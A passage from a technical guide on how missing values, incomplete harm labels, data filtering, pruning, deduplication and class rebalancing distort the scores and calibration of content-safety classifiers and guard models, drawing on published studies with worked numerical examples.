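Indicators generally improved the predictions, which is surprising because the gaps were random and unrelated to the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that the best prediction can change abruptly depending on whether the same value was observed or filled in, and that an indicator lets the model use a different rule for each case. To test this, they shuffled the indicators within each row, so that the indicators showed how many values were missing but not which ones. Predictions stayed the same for XGBoost but got worse for the other two models, which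 supports the explanation at least for those two.

Imputation works best when the gaps are random. When the researchers made high values more likely to be missing, better guesses helped even less. Without indicators marking which values were missing, better guesses reduced the average accuracy of two of the models, because a filled-in mean is easier to distinguish from real data than a realistic guess is.

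These findings are about predicting numbers, but studies of classification have found much the same. Le Morvan and Varoquaux cite a benchmark on large health databases in which no method was significantly better than mean imputation with an indicator. Three kinds of imputation also gave similar results in *Effects of Different Missing Data Imputation Techniques*, a study of models that predict undiagnosed diabetes in South Africa. A team with limited time should therefore add indicators before trying more elaborate imputation.

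### Calibration after imputation

Filling in missing values accurately doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities, and many developers don't check whether their probabilities are accurate. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*, a review of prediction models, lists several that filled gaps with the mean or the patient's last recorded value and did not report calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that the imputation methods that guessed missing values most accurately did not always estimate their own uncertainty most reliably, though the study did not train classifiers on the filled-in data.

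Sisk and colleagues measured the calibration of the final model. They simulated patients with two risk factors, one of which was sometimes missing. A disease affected 10% of the patients. The researchers varied why values were missing and compared two methods of filling them in. Regression imputation predicts one value for each gap from the patient's other data. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each gap, fits a model to each completed dataset and combines the models.

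Statistics textbooks recommend including the label, here whether a patient became ill, when filling in missing training data by multiple imputation. But the label is unknown for a new patient. The researchers' most useful result was that, if a model would also face missing values in use, its predictions were far better calibrated when they left the label out of the imputation in both training and use than when they included it only in training.

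Regression imputation did especially badly when it used the outcome. It gave sick patients values typical of sick patients, so the risk factor looked more predictive than it was, and the model's estimates became too extreme. An abuse team would make the same mistake if it used the "abusive" label to fill in missing email ages.

Missing-value indicators made little difference in most of the simulations, with two exceptions. When missingness depended on the outcome and values were still missing in use, indicators improved the ranking and the Brier score beyond what the model achieved with complete data. When missingness depended on the outcome in training but no values were missing in use, indicators made the average risk estimate too low.

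In the email example, suppose the platform makes the field compulsory, and everyone who used to leave it blank now enters a value near the mean. The model with an indicator gives all these accounts a risk of 0.5%, because the accounts with such values in its training data were nearly all innocent. The true risk is now 2.4%, which is what the model without an indicator would predict. Abusers could cause the same failure if they noticed that accounts with blank fields were being blocked.

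The right way to handle gaps therefore depends on which ones will still exist when the classifier is in use. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction*, a plan for a heart disease model, makes this choice separately for each field. The researchers will use missingness indicators for tests whose absence is likely to be informative in use, such as a blood test that no doctor thought necessary, and multiple imputation for fields they expect to be complete in use. If a record doesn't mention a condition such as diabetes, they will assume that the patient doesn't have it.

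### Imputation and fairness

Missing values are often more common in some groups than in others, so how a team fills them can change how a classifier treats those groups. In *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026) tested this on three standard datasets about credit risk, income and reoffending. They created missing values in the training data at a rate of 50% for each of the three kinds of missingness. They then deleted the incomplete rows or filled the gaps with one of three methods, and trained four types of classifier.

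For each classifier, the study compared two groups, such as men and women, on three rates: how often the classifier predicted the favourable outcome, how often it did so correctly, and how often it did so wrongly. Smaller differences between the groups counted as fairer. The kind of missingness had little effect. Deleting incomplete rows gave the fairest results on average, and filling gaps with the most common value or with values from the most similar rows gave the least fair. On the credit data, fairer combinations tended to be less accurate, but the other two datasets showed no clear trade-off.

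This is weak support for deleting rows in a safety classifier. Bhatti and colleagues didn't test indicators, and they tested every model on complete data, so the results don't show what happens to people whose data are missing when the classifier scores them. In the South African diabetes study, deletion also reduced the models' ability to rank people by risk.

### Storing a missing label as "not harmful"

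The heart disease researchers' rule for diabetes has a close equivalent in labelling. One message can fall under several harm categories, and checking every message for all of them is expensive. Many datasets therefore record only the categories that someone noticed. Training on such data usually means treating every other category as absent. Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, call this "assume negative". With L categories and a score f for each, the training loss for one example is

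loss = −(1/L) × [sum of log f over recorded categories + sum of log(1 − f) over all others]

The second sum pushes down the score of every category without a label, including those that nobody checked.

Guard model developers use similar shortcuts to fill in missing labels. The training data for *GLiGuard* (2026) began with human labels of "safe" or "unsafe". For the unsafe examples, the developers asked GPT-4.1 to choose one of 14 harm categories. They marked the safe examples "benign" without checking them for individual harms, so the second round of labelling could not catch a harmful prompt that a human annotator had marked safe. An unsafe prompt that belonged in two categories received only one.

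Missing categories can do more damage when developers build new training examples from the labels. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard model from Meta that receives a list of forbidden categories with each conversation. To teach the model to follow the list, its developers sometimes removed the violated category from the list and changed the example's label to "safe".

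Removing a violated category from the list and relabeling the example as safe works only if the annotators recorded every violated category. In Llama Guard's data, the category counts add up to the number of prompts, so each prompt has only one recorded category. Suppose someone asks how to buy an illegal gun to kill themselves, and the annotator chooses the weapons category. Removing that category teaches the model to call the request safe even though self-harm is still on the list. The developers reduced this risk by defining some, but not all, of the categories so that they don't overlap.

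### How missing labels lower the scores

Suppose only 40% of the messages that contain threats have a "threat" label, and chance alone decides which ones. The team stores the rest as "not a threat". If a message has a true probability p of being a threat, the probability that it is labelled as one is 0.4 × p. A model that fits its training data perfectly learns this second number:

score = 0.4 × p

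Even a message that is certainly a threat gets a score of 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 flags nothing at all.

The ranking is still right, so ROC-AUC against the true labels doesn't change. Dividing the scores by 0.4 or lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 corrects the error. Adding a constant to the log-odds would correct for selection by label, but it doesn't work here because the missing labels multiply the probability instead of the odds. A test set with labels missing in the same way would hide the error, since 40% of the messages that score 0.4 would have the label.

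Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues (2021) describe a more extreme case in *Multi-label Classification with Partial Annotations using Class-aware Selective Loss*. In a set of about 82,000 photographs, 45,200 show a person. The researchers argue that if only 1,000 of these kept the "person" label, wrong labels would cause most of the model's apparent errors, and its confidence would fall considerably. By the formula above, an ideal model would never score "person" above about 0.02.

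In practice, annotators don't miss labels at random. Suppose they label 80% of explicit threats but only 20% of veiled ones. A message that is certainly a veiled threat scores 0.2, while a crude joke with a 30% chance of being an explicit threat scores 0.24. The joke ranks above the threat, so the ranking is wrong as well as the scores, and no single correction to the scores can fix it.

Missing labels also hurt ranking when training data are limited. Cole and colleagues took fully labelled photographs, kept one randomly chosen label for each and marked all other categories as negative. On COCO, which covers 80 kinds of object, mean average precision (PR-AUC averaged over categories, on a scale of 0 to 100) fell from 75.8 to 64.1. Some of the loss may arise because labels are missing more often from photographs with more kinds of object. A photograph with five kinds keeps each label only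 a fifth of the time.

Label smoothing, which takes little extra computation, recovered part of the lost performance. The model trains towards 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, so a wrong negative label penalizes it less. This raised the result on COCO to 66.9, and to 69.2 when the researchers trained only the final layer at first.

### Gaps in OpenAI's public test set

Missing labels can also distort tests. OpenAI released 1,680 labelled texts with its 2022 paper on moderation, and many developers of guard models have since used them as a benchmark. Each text can have a yes or no label for each of eight categories. According to the notes released with the data, a category missing from a text's record means the answer is unknown.

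Published evaluations generally treat the categories as yes-or-no flags. In their calibration study, Liu and colleagues divide the set into 1,158 safe and 522 unsafe texts. These account for all 1,680 texts, so they set none aside as unknown. They presumably counted a text as safe if it had some unknown categories but no "yes".

The problem is probably worse in results for single categories. To score Llama Guard on one category, Inan and colleagues counted every text without that label as a negative. If the model correctly found self-harm in a text whose self-harm label was unknown, this counted as a false alarm. When they scored the competing moderation services, they left out texts that belonged to other harm categories. This made the task easier for the competitors, as the researchers acknowledge, and it would also have removed some of the texts with unknown labels.

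Other evaluations account for overlapping categories but not for missing labels. *AEGIS* (2024) counts a text with two recorded labels once under each. *Aegis2.0* (2025) groups related categories into broader themes and counts a prediction as right if it falls under the correct theme. Confusing two kinds of violence is then not an error, but correctly predicting self-harm on a text that has only a violence label still is.

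How an evaluator treats missing labels can substantially change a classifier's measured precision. Suppose a model flags 100 texts for self-harm, and the labels are "yes" for 60, "no" for 10 and unknown for 30. Counting the unknowns as "no" gives a precision of 60%, while leaving them out gives 86%. The true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Leaving them out is better if labels are missing at random, but it makes the test too easy if annotators skipped the difficult texts. An evaluator can avoid choosing between the two methods by reporting the full range.

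### Training on one label per prompt

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the problem on toxic text in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*. They adapted three public datasets to 15 categories of harm. Six annotators labeled 88,762 training examples with only the most prominent category. Ten annotators marked every category that applied to another 15,063 examples, used for validation and testing, and a majority vote decided the final labels.

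The fully labelled examples have 24,034 labels, or about 1.6 each. If the training examples are similar and all have at least one harm, one label per example captures roughly 63% of their harms. A category that usually accompanies a more obvious harm, such as economic harm in a request about fraud, will lose a far larger share of its labels than one that is usually the main harm.

To fill the gaps, Kou and colleagues generated pseudo-labels, which are labels guessed by a model. Their method first gives each example a score for each category, based partly on similar examples. For each category, it then labels the highest-scoring training examples as positive, in the same proportion as in the fully labelled validation set. If 5% of validation examples involve fraud, the top 500 of 10,000 training examples get a fraud label. Finally, the classifier learns which categories tend to occur together.

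They compared this method with an earlier one that trains on averaged annotator scores, using the language model RoBERTa as the base for both. The new method raised mean average precision from 0.445 to 0.503 on prompts from the first dataset, from 0.168 to 0.206 on hateful posts, and from 0.298 to 0.306 on chatbot answers. It came first in eight of nine comparisons across three base models and three datasets.

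The pseudo-labels account for only part of this gain. When the researchers added the parts of their method one at a time, the pseudo-labelling step raised the score by 0.004 to 0.020. The method also uses the fully labelled validation data to set category frequencies and learn which harms occur together, so part of its advantage may come from additional labelled data.

Kou and colleagues also prove that pseudo-labels work at least as well as assuming negatives, provided the pseudo-labels are wrong no more often than the assumed negatives. A team would need to check this condition, because it can be false. On a set of bird photographs with more than 30 labels each, Cole and colleagues tried a method that estimates missing labels during training. It reached a mean average precision of 15.0, compared with 19.1 for assuming negatives.

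Even careful labelling leaves gaps. One example from Kou and colleagues is a question about how to trick someone into sending money online. The reference label is only "illegal activity", so their classifier's additional predictions of fraud and economic harm would count as errors. A majority vote removes any category that most annotators overlook.

### Ignoring gaps or treating them selectively

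A simpler option is to leave unknown labels out of the loss, so that they don't push the score up or down. This works only if the data includes some confirmed negatives. If annotators recorded only the harms they found, the model can reach a perfect training loss by calling everything harmful, as Cole and colleagues point out.

Dropping unlabeled messages can change the proportion of threats in the training data, which shifts the odds that the model learns. If annotators labeled a larger share of the real threats than of the harmless messages, the model's scores will be too high. Treating unlabeled messages as harmless would make the scores too low, because some of those messages are threats.

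Whether it works better to ignore missing labels or assume they are negative depends on how the labels went missing. When Ben-Baruch and colleagues deleted each label in COCO with the same probability, ignoring the missing labels worked better, but assuming they were negative worked better when the researchers kept a fixed number of positive and negative labels for each category.

They then proposed a selective loss, which decides case by case. It ignores a gap if the model gives that category one of its highest scores for the image, or if the category appears to be common in the whole dataset. It treats all other gaps as negative. To estimate how common each category is, they first trained a temporary model that ignored every gap. They tested the method on two large image collections with incomplete labels and reported these values of mean average precision:

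| Treatment of missing labels | OpenImages, all categories | LVIS, all categories | LVIS, "person" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 85.38 | 74.49 | 99.81 |
| Assume negative | 85.35 | 77.82 | 97.20 |
| Selective | 86.72 | 78.57 | 99.81 |

The selective method did best overall, but it also used a different loss function. With that loss function, treating missing labels as negative scored 86.28 on OpenImages, so selection added only 0.44 points.

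The method may suit harmful content less well. Most harms are rare, so the rule for common categories would seldom apply, and a harm that the model misses would still count as negative. Under the other rule, the selective loss leaves out unchecked labels with high scores. If an innocent chemistry question gets a high score for weapons and nobody has checked that label, the model learns nothing from the kind of example that could correct its false alarms.

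All of these methods still need some complete labels. A team can have annotators check every category on a separate sample and compare the results with the existing labels. If they find 200 real threats and 80 of them already had the label, the existing labels include about 40% of real threats, with a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points. The team can compare that share for explicit and veiled threats to see whether dividing all the scores by one number is enough.

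## Removing examples before training

A team can delete an incomplete example instead of filling the gap. In the email example, the classifier would then be trained on no accounts that left the field blank. Teams also delete examples when annotators disagreed about them, a label looks wrong, the dataset is too large or repetitive, or a category is too small. Developers of reward models filter preference pairs for similar reasons. If a filter removes a larger share of the harmful examples than of the safe ones, the selection formula implies that the classifier's scores will be too low.

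### Disagreement between annotators

Suppose several annotators label each message, and the team keeps only the messages on which most of them agree. If this keeps 95% of safe messages and 50% of harmful ones, the odds of harm in the training data are 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, times the true odds. A message with a 0.60 true probability of being harmful has odds of 1.5. In the filtered data its odds are 0.79, or a probability of 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would let the message through.

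Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, provide real figures. They had five crowdworkers judge whether each of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the US election or Black Lives Matter was offensive. Because they had deliberately chosen many difficult tweets, they then estimated how the votes would fall across their full collection of about 400,000. Taking the majority vote as the label, their estimates imply the following:

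| Vote | Share of non-offensive tweets | Share of offensive tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 74% | 30% |
| 4 to 1 | 17% | 31% |
| 3 to 2 | 9% | 39% |

Dropping tweets with 3-to-2 votes would keep 91% of the non-offensive tweets but only 61% of the offensive ones, reducing the offensive share of the data from 11.4% to 8.0%. Requiring a unanimous vote would reduce that share to about 5%. At these average rates, a true probability of 0.60 that a tweet is offensive would become 0.50 under the first rule and 0.38 under the second.

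The researchers also relabelled 1,173 tweets from Offenseval, a popular benchmark, under guidelines that counted profanity as offensive. The gap between the classes was smaller here: dropping tweets with 3-to-2 votes would keep 94% of the non-offensive tweets and 80% of the offensive ones. The explicit rule about profanity may have prevented some disagreements between annotators.

Average rates describe the effect only when the classifier can't tell which messages annotators would dispute. If it can, the filter makes its scores too extreme. Suppose five annotators vote independently on messages of one kind, and each has a 60% chance of voting "harmful". Out of 1,000 such messages, about 337 get at least four "harmful" votes and 87 get at least four "safe" votes. The filter drops the other 576. Of the remaining messages, 79% are labeled "harmful", compared with 68% if the team had kept every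 message and used the majority vote. If each annotator instead had a 40% chance of voting "harmful", the filter would lower the share labeled "harmful" by the same amount.

The researchers had already removed careless annotators, and the disputed tweets were mostly hard to interpret. Some needed context, some expressed anger at nobody in particular, and many were rhetorical questions. An agreement filter would remove much of this speech from the training data, so the classifier's labels for similar tweets in use would be guesses.

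There is still a case for the filter. Leonardelli and colleagues trained classifiers on tweets with different levels of agreement and tested them on a mixture of all levels:

| Training data | Number of tweets | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-to-0 votes | 900 | 0.746 |
| 5-to-0 and 4-to-1 votes | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| All tweets | 2,700 | 0.745 |
| All tweets, random labels for 3-to-2 votes | 2,700 | 0.719 |
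| 3-to-2 votes only | 900 | 0.639 |
| 3-to-2 votes only, random labels | 900 | 0.505 |

Leaving out the disputed tweets raised F1 slightly, from 0.745 to 0.755. On disputed test tweets, training on the 1,800 agreed tweets did no worse than training on the 900 disputed ones (F1 of 0.574 versus 0.567). But the disputed labels were clearly better than random ones, so they contain information.

The main danger of a real agreement filter is that it would change the proportions of the classes, and this experiment does not test that. The researchers made half of each training set offensive at every level of agreement, so removing disputed tweets left the proportions the same. Even if the proportions had changed, F1 would not show how that change affected calibration.

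Removing disputed examples from the test data as well makes any classifier look better. The classifier trained on the 1,800 agreed tweets had an F1 of 0.860 on unanimous test tweets. Across 81 systems that entered the Offenseval competition, average F1 was 0.915 on unanimous tweets and 0.656 on disputed ones. About 90% of the sampled benchmark tweets had at least four matching votes, which probably explains much of why scores in that competition were high.

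A team can also keep disputed messages and record the disagreement in their labels. It can train the classifier to predict the share of votes, such as 0.6 for a 3-to-2 vote, or give these messages their own label, as the guard model Qwen3Guard does with "controversial".

### Suspected label errors

Wrong labels do the most damage to rare classes. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and annotators wrongly mark 1% of the safe ones as harmful. Those 990 safe messages then make up almost half of the examples labeled harmful. In Leonardelli and colleagues' experiment, dropping the tweets with random labels raised F1 from 0.719 to 0.755. Teams therefore have good reason to look for wrong labels, but the usual way of finding them is biased against rare classes.

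A common way to filter data is to train a model and drop the examples with the highest loss as suspected labeling errors. An example's loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to its recorded label. If a model has learned only the base rate and gives every message a 1% probability of harm, its loss is 4.6 on every message labeled harmful and 0.01 on every message labeled safe. The messages labeled harmful are therefore dropped first, even if every label is right.

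A trained model does better, but it still has high loss on harmful messages that it doesn't recognise. Suppose the team drops the 2% of examples with the highest loss, and half of the 1,000 harmful messages are among them. The dataset shrinks only from 100,000 to 98,000, but the harmful messages fall from 1,000 to 500, so their share drops from 1% to 0.51%. A reader told only that "the filter removed 2% of the data" would not know that it removed half of the harmful messages.

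The filter also removes some kinds of harmful messages more than others. It keeps crude threats, which the model recognises, and drops veiled ones. If it removes 90% of the harmful messages in a veiled style and 1% of the safe ones, a message in that style with a true probability of 0.50 of being harmful gets a score of about 0.09.

Confident learning, another popular method, reduces the bias by using a different cut-off for each label. A label's cut-off is the average probability that the model gives it among examples with that label. The method flags an example when the model's probability for the opposite label reaches that label's cut-off. Suppose the cut-offs are 0.99 for safe and 0.40 for harmful. A message labelled harmful with a harm score of 0.05 has a 0.95 probability of being safe, which is below 0.99, so it stays. A message labelled safe is flagged if its harm score is 0.40 or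 higher. The method still flags harmful messages with scores of 0.01 or lower, which are the ones the model is worst at recognising.

### Correcting labels instead of dropping examples

A high loss can mean that the label is wrong or that the example is difficult. A person can usually tell which, and checking is often cheap. Hakimi and colleagues paid crowdworkers 8.3 cents per label, and at that rate a second label for all 2,000 messages in the example would cost $166.

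OpenAI used a check of this kind for its moderation classifier. As Markov and colleagues describe it, the team periodically split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half, so that neither model scored examples whose labels it had memorised. The team flagged every example where the prediction differed from the label and audited a random sample of them. If more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the flagged examples.

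Relabelling flagged examples instead of dropping them protects small categories. If a harm has only 20 examples, each model trains on about ten of them and may well score the other ten as safe. Dropping the flagged examples would then delete most of the category, whereas an annotator who rechecked them would confirm the labels.

The check can miss mistakes that annotators make consistently. If they always mislabel a certain kind of message, both halves contain the same mistake and the models' predictions will match the wrong labels. The 30% rule can also leave many errors in place. If 25% of 2,000 flagged examples are mislabeled, the rule doesn't require relabeling, and about 500 wrong labels could remain. Common categories may dominate the audit sample, so a team would do better to apply the rule to each category separately.

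Markov and colleagues at OpenAI routinely audited their annotators' labels for each category separately. They found that auditing random examples was of little use, because most content is obviously safe and auditors almost always agreed with the annotators. Instead, they audited ten examples per category that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model scored above 50%. The first ten reveal safe content that annotators labelled harmful, and the other ten reveal harmful content that annotators missed. Twenty examples give only a rough estimate, and the audit can't find harmful content that both the annotators and the model missed.

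### Pruning and deduplication

Pruning means dropping examples that seem to add little, usually to save computing time. A typical method scores each example by the model's loss or uncertainty and keeps a fixed share of the data. The clearest evidence of how pruning by these scores affects individual classes comes from image classification experiments.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) measured class balance on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, by comparing the sizes of randomly chosen pairs of classes. Pruning made the class sizes much less equal, whether the researchers dropped the easy images or the hard ones. *DRoP* (2024) examined a method that scores images by how uncertain the model is during training. Using it to keep 10% of the CIFAR-100 dataset removed entire classes. The method tended to prune most heavily the classes that were already difficult for the model,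 yet average accuracy stayed high.

*UNSEEN* (2025) found a similar pattern with a score based on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. As the researchers pruned more data, differences in accuracy between classes grew rapidly. The differences stayed much smaller when models scored only examples they had not trained on, as in OpenAI's label check. Newer methods change the selection during training, but *RCAP* (2026) criticises leading ones for ignoring accuracy on the worst-performing group.

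These datasets contain ordinary objects, so the size of the effect on harmful text is unknown. But a harm category is often both rare and difficult, and a team that checked only average accuracy would not notice if pruning removed it.

To avoid removing too much of any one class, *Beyond neural scaling laws* sets a minimum for each class, equal to half of what it would keep if every class were pruned by the same fraction. If a team keeps 20% of its data, a category with 1,000 examples keeps at least 100. A safety team can go further and keep every harmful example, which adds little to the training set when harmful examples are 1% of the data. If it then drops safe examples at random, it can correct the classifier's scores for the known change in the odds that an example is harmful.

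Deduplication deletes copies of the same text. It stops a model from memorising a repeated message, but it can also remove many harmful examples, because spammers and scammers often paste one message many times. If 500 of 1,000 harmful messages are copies of one scam, deduplication leaves 501, and the harmful share of a large dataset falls by about half. This may be worthwhile, since 500 copies teach the classifier little more than one. The team still needs the original counts to estimate the base rate of harmful messages.

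Deduplication is riskier for short, ambiguous texts. Suppose "you're dead" appears 100 times, 20 as a threat and 80 as a joke between gamers. A classifier trained on all the copies can learn to give it a harm score of 0.2. Deduplication leaves one copy with one label, and the score moves towards 0 or 1 depending on which copy survived. A team can avoid this by storing the number of originals and the share labelled "harmful" with the remaining copy.

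### Categories with too few examples

Teams often set a minimum number of examples per category. This makes statistical sense because a handful of cases is too few to estimate an error rate well. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied how content filters treat sentences that mention different world regions. They left seven of the 17 regions out of the main analysis because each had fewer than 50 sentences. As a result, the study provides less evidence about unfair filtering for the regions that people seldom write about.

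If a team deletes a harm category and removes its examples from the training data, the classifier has to extrapolate to that harm from the remaining examples. Leaving the examples in without a harm label is worse, because the classifier learns that they are safe.

Merging a small category into a larger one keeps the examples but hides how well the classifier detects them. Suppose a team merges 50 threats into a category with 950 insults. A classifier that catches 95% of the insults and 20% of the threats has a recall of 91% on the merged category. The team also can no longer set a lower threshold for threats, even if missing a threat does far more harm than missing an insult.

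OpenAI's guidelines distinguished three kinds of forbidden sexual content: content involving minors, other acts that would be illegal in real life, and legal erotic content. The classifier merged these into one label for sexual content and had an additional label only for content involving minors. It also had separate labels for hateful threats and extremely graphic violence, so the most severe harms kept their own scores and thresholds even though they were rare.

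For subcategories that still had almost no examples after several rounds of active learning, Markov and colleagues showed a language model existing examples, had it write similar ones, and sent those to annotators. Unlike the larger synthetic set, these texts had human labels, and they clearly improved the classifier.

### Filtering the base model's pretraining text

A guard model starts from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, which developers also filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, near-duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal information. Developers use such filters to make the language model safer, but the filters can also leave it less able to recognise harmful content.

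Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4, a collection of web text. They used a classifier to score each document for toxicity and removed those above a threshold. They then measured how well each model identified toxic text and how much of it the model produced, relative to a model trained on all the documents:

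| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

A moderate filter therefore reduced toxic output a lot and made detection only slightly worse. The strictest filter's average score understates the damage it did on some tests. Its score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 on the ToxiGen test set, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the fourth round of DynaHate, a set of examples that people wrote to fool a hate speech classifier.

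Having less text to learn from doesn't explain the loss. Longpre and colleagues also tested a filter for writing quality that removed 54% of the documents, and it improved toxicity identification by 1.8%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. As the 4chan share rose from 0% to 25%, the models became steadily better at detecting toxic text. Simple classifiers that use the models' internal activations also became more accurate, by about one percentage point on average. Some of the benefit could come from the additional text, because the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

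The clearer internal representation also made toxicity easier to suppress. Without intervention, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean one, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on ToxiGen prompts. After the researchers weakly shifted both models' activations away from toxicity, the 4chan model scored 16.3 and the clean model scored 36.3. General language performance was almost the same.

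Removing a subject from training data has a different effect from removing a tone such as toxicity. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Models trained on the filtered data could still tell medical words from other words almost as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, and the gap closed as the models grew. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model only has to detect that such material differs from its training data. A model can't recognize toxicity this way, because toxic messages are mostly made of words that also appear in harmless text.

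But the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A guard model has to separate dangerous questions from innocent ones on the same subject. If the result carries over, a guard model built on text without weapons chemistry might recognise the subject and flag students along with attackers.

The method of removal also affected the results when the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. A model trained without individual medical words refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. A model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

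*Deep Ignorance* (2025) similarly found that filtering could durably suppress knowledge related to biological weapons, but that it did not give the same protection against toxic behaviour or compliance with harmful requests.

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a model from scratch on the rest. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers found no significant loss in science, mathematics, code or prose. They did not report whether the filtered model was worse at detecting weapons content, so the result supports filtering more for a model that answers questions than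 for one that will become a safety classifier.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that tests on synthetic documents may not show how well a filter will work on real text. Among the classifiers they compared on synthetic documents, a large model that followed written instructions scored best, with an F1 of 0.96, while a small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Filtering real text with both in sequence slightly increased the trained model's dangerous knowledge, whereas filtering with the small classifier alone reduced it. The team suspects that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

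Filters can also differ in what they flag as harmful. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four safety classifiers on the same 7.94 million images. The classifiers flagged 1.2%, 1.7%, 2.4% and 12.8% of them. At least one of the other three classifiers flagged 14.7% of the images that the first one passed, but two or more flagged only 1.0%. Most of the additional removals would therefore depend on a single classifier's policy.

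The stricter policy helped only modestly. Friedrich and colleagues trained image generators on the data and tested them mainly with prompts designed to produce unsafe pictures. Without filtering, 20.6% of the pictures were unsafe. Removing the images flagged by the first classifier reduced this to 16.6%, and removing those flagged by any of the four reduced it to 13.6%.

Text filters also remove a lot of harmless material about particular groups. Stranisci and colleagues compared four pretraining filters and three guard models on web sentences that at least one filter had flagged. A list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Llama Guard, one of the guard models, flagged 38.1% and 21.5%. Two students who reviewed a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The sample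 included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the share could be different for typical flagged text.

A base model trained on such filtered text sees fewer ordinary sentences about transgender people. A guard model built on it may need more examples labelled safe that mention transgender people, or it could make a mistake like the one OpenAI's classifier made with "all immigrants".

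Developers can also change harmful text instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages with explanations and context. One page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They also turned harmful passages into requests that an assistant refuses, and inserted a tag to mark unsafe text. Together with filtering, these steps cut the success rate of attacks on the trained model from 38.8% to 8.4%. Tagging seems the most promising step for a future guard model, because the model still trains on the harmful text and learns that it is harmful. The paper's tests focused on harmful answers, excessive refusals and general ability, so they don't show whether tagging improves detection.

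## How changing class proportions changes the scores

Many teams deliberately change the proportions of harmful and safe examples, in addition to the accidental changes that filters cause. They usually do this because a classifier trained on data where harm is very rare seems to miss nearly all of it. If only 1% of messages are harmful, a well-calibrated classifier may score few of the harmful ones above 0.5, the default threshold in much software. Balancing the classes before training raises the scores, so more harmful messages pass 0.5. But the scores then overstate the probability of harm, and the operator could have caught the same messages by lowering the threshold.

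### Four ways to balance the classes

Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful messages and 99,000 safe ones. Undersampling keeps all the harmful messages and a random 1,000 of the safe ones. Oversampling keeps everything and adds random copies of harmful messages until there are 99,000 of them, so each appears about 99 times.

SMOTE, short for synthetic minority over-sampling technique, invents new harmful examples instead of copying old ones. It treats each example as a point whose coordinates are its features:

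1. Take a harmful example, x_i.
2. Find its five nearest neighbours among the other harmful examples.
3. Pick one of these neighbours, x_j, at random.
4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1, and add a new harmful example at

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i)

The team repeats this until the classes are equal in size. For example, suppose an abusive account is 10 days old and sends 200 messages a day, and its neighbour is 30 days old and sends 100. With λ = 0.25, SMOTE adds an abusive account that is 15 days old and sends 175. Intharah and colleagues examined 37 methods based on SMOTE. Most change which examples to start from or which neighbours to use.

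SMOTE needs numerical features, so it suits tables of account data better than text. To use it on messages, a team has to convert each message into a list of numbers, and a point halfway between two such lists may not correspond to any message a person could write. Yes-or-no features need rounding or a modified version of SMOTE.

Class weighting leaves the data alone and changes the training loss. For a message with score s,

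loss = −w × log(s) if the message is harmful

loss = −log(1 − s) if the message is safe

With w = 99, the 1,000 harmful messages together carry as much weight as the 99,000 safe ones.

### How the scores shift

The selection formula gives the effect of undersampling. The team keeps every harmful message, so k1 = 1, and a share β of the safe ones, so k0 = β. A message whose true probability of being harmful is p then gets the score

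p_s = p / (p + β(1 − p))

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive this formula and call the effect "warping". In the example, β is 1/99:

| True probability of harm | Score after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.990 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 |

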